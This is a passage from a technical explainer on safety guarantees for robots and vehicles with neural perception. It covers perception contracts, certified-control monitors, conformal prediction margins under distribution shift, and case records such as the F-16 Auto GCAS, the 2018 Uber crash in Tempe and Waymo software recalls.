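They also added a runtime monitor that checks for activity patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. It passed 82.1 per cent of the images, and the heading was right for 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent overall. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. With a limit of ten, the chance under the model that ten successive images all fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

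That figure assumes that each image is drawn independently from the same distribution as the data, but a truck on the taxiway would be in all ten images. The monitor might reject all of them, and the aircraft would then stop, which is a good outcome. But the monitor's patterns come from errors on ordinary images, so it might also pass all ten. The table has a similar weakness. TaxiNet never output "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero.

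Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume representative data and no distribution shift. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes these assumptions slightly by using a separate table for each environment condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks the guarantee against data from the place of deployment. Both methods help with conditions that somebody has thought of or recorded.

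### Perception contracts

A different approach is to ask how wrong the perception system can be before the machine becomes unsafe. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls its version a *perception contract*. For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of permitted readings. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the actual reading lies in M(x).
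- **Correctness:** the machine stays safe if it receives any readings at all from M(x).

If both hold, the machine is safe, and the proof does not require analysing the inside of the network. Suppose the corridor robot's distance readings are wrong by at most 10 per cent. At 4 m/s it needs a true gap of at least 4.4 m, as calculated earlier. At that distance the reading could be as high as 4.84 m. A robot that brakes whenever the reading is below 4.84 m is therefore safe for every error the contract allows. If fog raises the error to 30 per cent, the threshold needs to be 5.72 m.

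The correctness part is ordinary verification with bounded uncertainty. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the perception error as an adversary to the controller, as the previous section did with the disturbance. *VISION-SLS* (2026) designs the controller and the planned path together around an error bound. Its controller was safe in every run of a model-car driving task, compared with 93 per cent of runs for an earlier method, but its guarantee also depends on the bound being valid.

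Conformance is the weak part because the safety proof requires every reading to meet the contract, and engineers can only test samples. Li and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples needed. With about 34,500 random samples, engineers can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true rate of conforming readings is no more than one percentage point below the measured rate. If 99.9 per cent of the samples conform, the true rate could still be as low as 98.9 per cent. At that rate, six or seven readings would break the contract, on average, in a one-minute landing with ten readings a second.

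Li and colleagues applied the method to a racing drone and to an aircraft landing system that starts 2,300 m from touchdown. If the system isn't safe under all conditions, their algorithm narrows the conditions until it can prove safety or finds a counterexample. It found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe, which is a practical result because an operator can forbid landings into a low sun.

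Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing described two tasks, lining up with the runway and checking that it is free of obstacles. The only result he gave was better alignment in simulations. Alignment is also the easier task to put in a contract, because its error can be expressed as a number.

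Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts while the vehicle is driving. Given a reading, their software estimates the set of true states that could have produced it, and the vehicle acts as if the most dangerous one were true. In the corridor example, a reading of 4.84 m could mean a true distance of 4.4 m, so the robot would plan for 4.4 m. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had led to safety violations. It prevented the violations in 33 scenarios and made the corrected trips only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to contracts that were learned from data and didn't fully hold.

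One of the paper's pictures shows a car that the detector misses altogether in bad weather. A contract about distance errors doesn't help here, because the detector reports no distance to correct. Engineers could add "nothing there" to the permitted readings for a road with a car on it. But then "nothing there" could always mean a car just ahead, and a vehicle that plans for the worst case could never move. The same problem arises when the network doesn't recognise a new kind of object. The contract is false for that object, and the vehicle cannot detect that it is false.

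### Making the main system prove that the path is clear

Jackson and colleagues try to make a safety argument that does not depend on the neural network. They object to conventional safety monitors in cars because the backup controller in a Simplex design usually relies on the same perception system as the main controller. That system then has to be correct too, and in a car it is more complicated and error-prone than the controller.

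Jackson and colleagues rejected giving the monitor its own, simpler perception because they want a monitor with three properties. It should be *verifiable*, meaning small enough to prove correct; *tolerant*, so that it doesn't brake on a motorway for no reason; and *sensitive*, so that it prevents collisions over a wide range of normal conditions.

Snow is an example of this conflict, because snowflakes reflect lidar beams. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the beams report something close, it will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than that. If the threshold is much lower, the monitor will brake for snow. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes a more sophisticated algorithm, which probably makes the monitor too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars have, is simple and tolerant but may brake too late to avoid a crash.

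This argument rests on experience, not a theorem. In an earlier version, also called *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues wrote that the conventional monitor "fails to satisfy all three properties". The later version says only that the monitor is unlikely to satisfy them all. The weaker claim is right because a better sensor could make the monitor good enough.

Their alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main system, which can use any algorithm, must give the monitor a *certificate* containing its proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. (This differs from a barrier certificate, which is a function.) The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can select readings but can't invent them.

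For driving straight ahead, the certificate is a set of lidar points, and the monitor checks three things:

1. Every point is farther away than the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

Each point shows that a laser beam travelled at least that far without hitting anything. If the points may be at most 10 cm apart horizontally and 20 cm vertically, a box 40 cm wide and 40 cm high within the stopping distance would block several beams, so those beams couldn't have produced the points in the certificate. If the main system mistakes the box for snow and leaves out its reflections, the certificate fails the third check because it has a 40 cm hole, whereas real snowflakes leave only small holes.

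Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the controller and its libraries had 2,162. The researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti. When they altered the controller to filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The lidar version did not yet include the cryptographic signatures, although separate timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take about 1.4 milliseconds.

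This approach is best suited to objects that nobody anticipated, because the monitor doesn't need to identify them. A sofa, a cow and a box all block laser beams. The car will sometimes brake unnecessarily, since the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The proof also covers only objects that exceed both the width limit and the height limit, so the monitor can miss a thin pole or a slanting bar. A sheet of glass may let the beams through, and a hole in the road doesn't block them. Each certificate shows that the path is clear at one moment, so safety still depends on an assumption about how fast things can move into the path.

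### A barrier function on lidar readings

The barrier certificate in the corridor contained the position of the wall, so it failed when the box appeared. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, avoid this by making the barrier a function of the lidar readings. The function combines the distance to the nearest points with a correction learned by a neural network, and it needs no map. When a new obstacle comes into view, the readings change, and so does the barrier's value.

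Before each move, the robot shifts and rotates the current lidar points to predict what it would measure after each possible action, and it rejects actions that break the barrier condition. A second learned function guides it towards its goal. If that function conflicts with the barrier condition, the robot explores along the edge of the obstacle until it can make progress again.

In 500 simulated environments with randomly placed obstacles, the robot never collided, and it reached its goal within 10 seconds in 93.2 per cent of runs. A planner that recomputed its path at every step was safe in 99.6 per cent of runs but needed more than five times as much computing time. A controller whose barrier used the robot's position instead of lidar readings had more collisions, because it had in effect memorised where the obstacles were during training.

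Dawson and colleagues then ran the controller on a TurtleBot 3 and placed an obstacle in its path during the run. The robot steered round it without pausing and reached its goal. With its standard mapping and planning software, the robot got stuck when the new object appeared, and recovered only after turning on the spot to rebuild its map. This test is close to the example of the box in the corridor and used real hardware with noisy readings, but a demonstration can't establish a failure rate.

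The theorem behind the controller guarantees safety if the learned barrier function is valid. Dawson and colleagues tested the function on 100,000 sampled states and found an action that satisfied the barrier condition in every one. They say this "falls short of a formal proof", because the sample leaves out almost all states, and because sensor noise and errors in the predicted readings can break the guarantee anyway. A run of 100,000 successes shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 states in 100,000 fail. A robot that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, could still meet about one failing state per hour at that rate if it met states at random.

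As with certified control, the guarantee depends on an obstacle's shape, not on what kind of object it is. Dawson and colleagues assume that no obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between neighbouring beams. The TurtleBot used 32 beams, which are about 39 cm apart 2 m away from the robot. A chair leg fits between them, although the robot may detect it later as the beams sweep past.

The method is hard to extend to cameras. Shifting the lidar points predicts the next scan reasonably well, but there is no comparably simple way to predict the next image. Dawson and colleagues hoped to use a learned model to predict images.

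### Safe sets in a learned image representation

*Latent safety filters*, developed in 2025 and 2026, use such a model. One network, the *encoder*, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called its latent representation. A second network predicts the next representation from the current one and the robot's action. A third, trained on labelled examples, outputs a margin l(z), which is negative for images that show a failure. The filter can then approximate the safety value V from the previous section with the same update, using z instead of the state and omitting the disturbance, so it doesn't need the position of the robot or any object.

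When the robot's intended action would bring V close to zero, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value. This approach lets people label failures that are hard to describe geometrically, such as a spilled drink. But all the parts are learned from samples, so V is an estimate and the filter has no proof like the one for the lidar monitor.

An unfamiliar object is especially dangerous here, because the prediction network makes a prediction even for objects it has never seen. It may predict, for example, that the robot will drive straight through a ladder. Some filters therefore use several separately trained prediction networks, whose predictions nearly agree on familiar images but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. The filter adds states with large disagreement to the unsafe set, so it also steers the robot away from actions that lead towards them. Conformal methods,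 which the next section explains, can set the threshold for "large".

This is the same caution as treating unseen floor as an obstacle, applied to images. It works only if the object changes the representation. An encoder trained on empty corridors may represent a corridor with a cable across it almost the same way as an empty one. The prediction networks then give similar predictions, and the robot drives into the cable. Even when their predictions differ, the filter selects an escape using the same networks that have just proved unreliable, so a simple action such as braking may be safer for a robot that can stop.

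## Statistical guarantees and what happens when conditions shift

Engineers can still test a learned filter that has no proof. If they run the whole system many times and count the failures, they can calculate a statistical guarantee without writing equations for the camera, the network or the robot. The guarantee holds only if future runs come from the same *distribution* as the test runs, meaning that each kind of situation is as likely to occur as it was in the test.

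### What 1,000 safe runs show

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure. If its chance of a safe run were p, its chance of 1,000 safe runs in a row would be p¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 when p is 0.997. A robot less safe than that would pass this test less than one time in twenty. Engineers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot's chance of a safe run is at least 99.7 per cent.

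*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives a formula that also works when some runs fail. After N runs with k failures, the safe rate guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). For 1,000 runs, this is 99.7 per cent with no failures and about 99.5 per cent with one. For 10,000 runs with no failures, it is 99.97 per cent.

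The theorem treats the safe rate as random, and its proof sets the tolerance after counting the failures, although the standard result requires the tolerance to be fixed beforehand. The numbers are still right because the bound is the same as the classical exact confidence limit for a proportion.

The 99.7 per cent is about future runs, while the 95 per cent is about the random draw of the 1,000 test runs. If many teams tested robots this way, at most one team in twenty would claim too high a safe rate.

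At a safe rate of 99.7 per cent, a robot that makes 100 runs a day could still fail about twice a week. To show that failures are as rare as one in a billion, the figure from commercial aviation, engineers would need about three billion runs without a failure.

Small tests support much weaker guarantees. Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 runs. Five separately trained filters cut this to between 2 and 22 per cent. An ensemble, which uses whichever filter currently gives the highest safety estimate, cut it to 4 per cent, or two failures in 50 runs. That result guarantees a safe rate of only about 88 per cent. The best single filter failed once, so the test can't show whether it or the ensemble is safer.

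### A margin around a prediction

A robot that moves among people predicts where each person will go, and the prediction is always somewhat wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses a record of past errors to calculate a margin for the next prediction, which a planner can use to decide how much room to leave.

Suppose engineers record 99 pedestrians and note the largest distance between each pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during the whole walk. They accept a 5 per cent chance that the next pedestrian's error will exceed the robot's safety margin. To set the margin, they sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.8 m, the robot stays at least 0.8 m from the predicted position, plus room for its own body and the pedestrian's.

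This works because, if the next pedestrian comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the 99 old errors from smallest to largest. It lies within the margin if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95 per cent. The argument holds even for a poor predictor, which simply gets a large margin. It requires *exchangeability*, which means every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely.

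Each error is the largest from a pedestrian's whole walk. This matters because a margin that holds with 95 per cent probability at each separate moment could fail at some point for far more than 5 per cent of pedestrians.

The 95 per cent is an average over both the choice of the 99 recorded pedestrians and the next pedestrian. It would be the long-run success rate if engineers recorded 99 new people before every prediction. But a robot may use the same 99 for months, and if those people were unusually predictable, the margin will be too small to achieve 95 per cent coverage of later pedestrians. The true coverage varies between sets of 99 according to a Beta(95, 5) distribution, and is below 91 per cent for about one set in twenty.

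A stronger guarantee uses separate probabilities for the next run and the calibration data. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe these as the inner and outer probabilities. With 1,000 errors and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the ordinary rule sets the margin at the 901st smallest error. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a rule that sets it at the 939th, so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that this particular margin covers at least 90 per cent of future cases.

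Neither guarantee holds separately for each kind of pedestrian. If 5 per cent of pedestrians are running children, the margin could fail for every one of them and still cover 95 per cent of pedestrians. The planner must also find a path that keeps to the margin at every step, and in a dense crowd no such path may exist. Shortcuts in calculating the margin weaken the guarantee further. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a neural network estimates the margin during operation, and the robot doesn't quite meet its 99 per cent safety target.

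### How much a shift can cost

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which engineers collected their data and those the robot meets later. One measure of it is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A safe run is one such event, so if the distance is at most 0.02, a safe rate of 99.7 per cent can fall to 97.7 per cent at worst. Failures could then rise from 3 to 23 in every 1,000 runs.

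A distance of 0.02 could mean that one run in fifty now includes something that never occurred in the tests. If somebody permanently leaves a box in the corridor, every run includes it. The distance is then 1, and the guaranteed safe rate drops to zero. The robot may still be safe, but the old runs are no longer evidence that it is.

For an unknown kind of obstacle, nobody knows the distance between the old and new conditions, and estimating it takes many runs. If the obstacle turns up in one run in 50, there is a 36 per cent chance that it doesn't appear in the first 50 runs. It takes about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

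### Margins for a stated amount of change

*Robust conformal prediction* guarantees coverage for every distribution within a distance of the original that the engineers specify. Under the old conditions, the 97th smallest of the 99 errors covers 97 per cent of pedestrians. If the new conditions are within a total variation distance of 0.02, it still covers at least 95 per cent. If the 97th error is 1.1 m, the margin is 0.3 m larger than it would be without this protection.

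The required margin grows quickly with the distance. At a distance of 0.04, the margin must be the largest of the 99 errors. Above 0.05, no finite margin is enough, however much data the engineers have, because the shift alone could send more than 5 per cent of pedestrians anywhere.

A *Wasserstein distance* suits gradual changes better because it measures how far the errors move rather than how many of them change. If fog makes every prediction up to 10 cm worse, for example, adding 10 cm to the margin restores the guarantee.

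Engineers can also reweight the old errors. If they expect twice as many pedestrians at night as before, they count each night-time error more heavily. This requires them to estimate how much more common each situation has become, and it doesn't help with situations missing from the data.

### Margins that adjust during operation

*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need a stated distance. In a simple version, the margin grows by 19 cm whenever a pedestrian strays outside it (a miss) and shrinks by 1 cm whenever one doesn't. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every 19 successes, a miss rate of 5 per cent. If people become less predictable, misses become more frequent and the margin grows until the miss rate returns to 5 per cent.

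This guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. The misses may all occur when the crowd changes, which is when an adequate margin matters most. The margin also grows only after a miss, so the increase doesn't protect the pedestrian involved in that miss.

The more common version adjusts the tolerance instead of the margin. After several misses, the tolerance can reach zero, and only an infinite margin allows no misses. *CoCoNav* (2026), which tests robot navigation in crowds, found that adaptive margins repeatedly became infinite after a shift. No path can respect such a margin. Two methods that kept their margins bounded had a 100 per cent success rate in a crowd of eight pedestrians.

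### Calibration data generated to match the conditions

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, object that a long-run average doesn't make any particular trip safe. They also want to avoid the large margins that robust methods need when all the calibration data come from one setting. They assume that the robot can observe a quantity that accounts for the shift, such as traffic density or visibility. Their method has four steps:

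1. Before operation, engineers collect data under several conditions and train a *diffusion model*, a neural network that generates artificial samples. Given a value of the observed quantity, it generates typical prediction errors.
2. During operation, the robot measures the quantity.
3. The model generates several hundred errors for the measured value, and conformal prediction turns them into a margin.
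4. The robot enlarges the margin to allow for the difference between generated and real errors, and then plans its path.

They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor. One obstacle came towards the vehicle in the vehicle's lane, and another travelled in the other lane. In the original calibration data, both obstacles kept to their lanes. In ten shifted environments, they drifted sideways, a little farther in each one, and moved slightly faster. The observed quantity was their average sideways speed, which the vehicle measured briefly before planning. The diffusion model was trained on five of the ten environments, and the other five were new to it.

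The target was 90 per cent coverage. Rahaman and colleagues compared four kinds of margin, first with a vehicle that planned its whole path at the start:

- **Original data only.** Safety violations were frequent.
- **Generated data without the enlargement in step 4.** Some violations remained.
- **Generated data, with an enlargement estimated from test data.** The vehicle met the coverage target in all ten environments, with almost perfect safety.
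- **Generated data, with an enlargement calculated from a bound on the diffusion model's error.** The results were about as good.

When the vehicle replanned at every step, it collided less often even with the two weaker margins, because it could correct its path as the obstacles moved. If a vehicle has good feedback, counting only its collisions may therefore not reveal that its margin is inadequate.

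Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without generated data and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors. Rahaman and colleagues consider these times fast enough for real-time use, but their simulated vehicle acts every 125 milliseconds. The vehicle could perhaps reuse the generated errors while the observed quantity stays the same.

The calculated enlargement also seems to have weaker support than the paper suggests. The planner needs a limit on how far any single error can move, but the bound limits only a kind of average. If 1 per cent of the errors grow by a metre and the rest stay the same, that average is only 0.1 m. The bound also uses a constant that Rahaman and colleagues estimated from random samples. The good results are evidence that the enlargement was adequate in these ten environments, but not that it always will be.

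Four of the five new environments lay between environments the model had trained on, so the experiment mostly tested interpolation. But a box on the floor has no effect on the sideways speed of traffic, so the model would keep generating errors for ordinary traffic. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without some prior knowledge. For conditions without test data, they borrow data from the most similar conditions they have seen. They leave shifts that continue during a trip, and shifts caused by other agents reacting to the vehicle, for later work.

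### When people react to the controller

Such reactions are common. A car with a smaller margin drives closer to a pedestrian, who may then step aside or stop. The old data no longer apply, because they come from people reacting to a more cautious car. If engineers collect new data and change the margin again, the car drives differently and people react differently. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

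Their solution starts with a margin large enough to be safe and reduces it in stages. At each stage, the car drives many times with the current margin r, and conformal prediction gives the margin q that would have been enough. The next margin has to be larger than q, because people will react to the change. Let κ be the most by which the prediction error can grow for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin must satisfy

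r_next ≥ q + κ·|r_next − r|

Suppose r is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5. If the car cut its margin straight to 0.8 m, a change of 1.2 m, the errors could grow by 0.6 m to 1.4 m and exceed the margin. If it cut the margin to 1.2 m instead, a change of 0.8 m, the errors could grow by at most 0.4 m to 1.2 m, which the margin would still cover. The car can then collect new data and reduce the margin further.

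In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the predictor deliberately ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The margin settled at about 0.78 m, and coverage, meaning how often the pedestrian stayed within the margin, remained at the 90 per cent target. When the car recalibrated at each stage without allowing for the pedestrian's reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early stages and later recovered. Coverage also fell to near zero with a margin of about 0.54 m from a single calibration. Coverage does not measure how often the car hit anyone, and since the pedestrian moves away from the car, some movements outside the margin probably made a collision less likely.

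In a second simulation, with six small drones, every method was safe in every run. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to the change of margin. The new method still reduced the margin from 8 m to about 1 m, but it used a κ of 0.6, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ below one third.

The guarantee at each stage depends on κ being an upper bound on how strongly people react. This bound is an assumption about behaviour, like a top speed for pedestrians, but it is harder to check. A small change can cause a large, sudden reaction, as when a pedestrian decides at the last moment not to cross.

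In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) use no such limit. They recalibrate repeatedly and smooth the changes until the margin stops moving. The table shows their simulation results. A "miss" is a prediction whose margin didn't contain the other agent, and a successful run reaches the goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Two agents: misses (target 15%) | Two agents: successful runs | Three agents: misses (target 10%) | Three agents: runs with a collision | Three agents: successful runs |
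|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining of the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two agents, sometimes leaving the robot stuck, and far too optimistic with three. Engineers therefore can't assume that reactions will only make an old margin more cautious.

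Repeated calibration gives a guarantee only once the margin has settled, and the margin is certain to settle only if each change causes a smaller one. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds with three agents and no retraining, the margin began to change again. The runs that collect data along the way have no guarantee, which is a serious drawback if they involve real people.

Cherenson and Panagou guarantee coverage after each update for teams of robots. In one simulation, six drones of two types carry a load, and the margin allows for the difference between a drone's intended force and the force it applies. Coverage was 99.93 per cent for one type and 96.11 per cent for the other, against a target of 90 per cent. Cherenson and Panagou calculated the limit on the drones' reactions from the control software and from bounds on the force errors. Nobody can calculate such a limit for pedestrians,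 so the approach is more convincing for robots that one team has designed.

### When extra caution causes the shift

A controller can cause a shift even when no one is there to react to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a machine that must keep its position x at or above zero. In the model, a command u moves the machine at velocity u. The real velocity is −(1 + x)·u, so the machine moves in the opposite direction.

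The calibration runs use the constant command −0.3. The real machine moves away from zero, and every run is safe. In nine runs out of ten, the largest model error is at most about 1.34, so the engineers design a new controller with that margin. Near zero, this controller gives the command 1.34, which according to the model pushes the machine away from danger. The real machine instead moves towards zero and past it, from practically every starting position. The model error at zero is now 2.68, twice the margin, because a stronger command makes the error larger.

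The learned filters that Tabbara and colleagues tested had a milder form of the problem than a model with the wrong sign. The researchers used conformal prediction to make each filter intervene earlier, allowing for errors in its safety estimate. The filter with the largest correction had the highest crash rate, 22 per cent. It probably intervened far from danger, in states it had rarely met in training, where its actions were unreliable.

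The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues corrects for such shifts like the earlier one, using a limit on how much the model error can grow when the controller changes. The target was to cover the model error in 90 per cent of runs. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, a single calibration covered it in 66.8 per cent, simple recalibration in 87.2 per cent, and the corrected method in 99.8 per cent. All three methods avoided every obstacle in every run, so the experiment shows that the correction restores the statistical guarantee but not that it prevents crashes.

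A simpler remedy is to stop changing the controller and test it again. In the second phase of their method, Tabbara and colleagues run the finished system, with its corrected filter, from new random starting states, and the Beta formula applies to those runs. This accounts for every shift that the controller causes in the tested conditions, without the need to estimate a limit on reactions. Any later change to the controller requires new runs, though, and the starting states still have to match those in operation.

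### What sampling can do that a proof can't, and the reverse

The number of sample runs needed for a statistical guarantee doesn't grow with the size of the system. A thousand safe runs support the same guarantee of 99.7 per cent safety whether the system has two state variables or two thousand, while the best verification tools for neural controllers in closed loop handled at most twelve. The runs can include camera images, sensor noise and a network of any size, without requiring a model of any of them.

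A proof covers rare events better than sampling does. A sample would probably miss a combination of wind and braking that occurs once in a billion runs, but a proof covers it if the model includes it. A region that contains a robot's path with 95 per cent probability can also leave out a possible path that leads far away. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) derives the extra conditions on geometry and dynamics under which a region with good coverage also accurately shows where the system can go.

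Engineers can also base a formal proof on statistical bounds, as in the adaptive shield for trains. The proof is only as reliable as those bounds, but checking a few numbers is easier than checking a whole system.

Neither the proof nor the test covers a box in the corridor if nobody thought of boxes. The proof includes a written assumption that the corridor contains nothing but the wall, so anyone who sees a box can tell that the proof no longer applies. The figure of 99.7 per cent safe, from 1,000 test runs, depends on the same assumption because no box happened to be there during the runs, but the assumption is not written down. A reader can discover it only by asking how the engineers chose the runs.

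## What the record of deployed systems shows

Deployed systems meet situations that nobody modelled or tested, and investigators and regulators have documented some of them in detail. Most of the records concern cars, but the clearest success for a monitor with a backup controller comes from military aircraft.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in about three seconds at its average rate of descent.

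Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, treat Auto GCAS as a monitor and backup controller for a human pilot, who is the main controller. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin. It gets the aircraft's position from GPS, compares the path ahead with a digital terrain map, and takes over at the last instant. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so an early takeover would interrupt many safe manoeuvres. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

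Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force installed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Installation began in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

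According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and an automatic collision avoidance system can prevent 98 per cent of these. On these figures, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 deaths. It would prevent a much smaller share of aircraft losses, because only 26 per cent of those come from flight into the ground, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The system also took time to reach the fleet. Air Force Magazine reports that a pilot named LaCourse died in the same month as the system's first save, when installation had just begun.

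The terrain map is the model here, and it is unusually good. Mountains don't move, so the unsafe set hardly changes, and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere. But a mast missing from the map would be an unmodelled obstacle, like the box in the corridor. A terrain map can't show other aircraft, and the Air Force has developed a separate system to avoid them.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

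| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
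| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions. Two positions a second apart would have shown her walking across the road, but with only the latest one, the software usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it assumed that she would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified the object as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

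The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, and could have stopped in about 29 m at its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². By the time the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 27 m to stop and had only about 22 m.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. When the second was over, permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design didn't allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began a plan to slow gradually, and hit her at 39 mph. If full permitted braking had taken hold as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. (The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the real benefit would have been smaller.)

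The backup controller was a human operator, who was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off because the companies feared that the two radars would interfere and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is good evidence that a simple, independent backup could have saved the pedestrian, although real sensors might have done worse.

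The software detected the woman but misclassified her and then mishandled the emergency. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. A safety proof might not have covered her either, because she was crossing illegally and the "legal safety" that Pek and colleagues aim for covers only road users who obey the traffic rules. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a crash.

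### Objects that Waymo's cars saw and mishandled

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates thousands of driverless taxis in US cities. When it decides to recall its software over a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The remedy is usually a software update. The explanations in these reports are Waymo's own.

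| Problem | Recorded events | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup truck on tow | 2 collisions, December 2023 | Seen, but its movement wrongly predicted |
| Utility pole | 1 collision, May 2024 | Seen, but given a low "damage score" |
| Gates and chains | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | Detection or response (Waymo doesn't specify) |
| School buses | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | Seen and mishandled |
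| Flooded road | 1 car, April 2026 | Seen and mishandled |
| Freeway construction zones | 13 cars, April and May 2026 | Unrecognised, or seen and mishandled |
| Police officer's stop signal | 1 collision, May 2026 | Seen, but not remembered |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, October and November 2026 | Closure not correctly recognised |

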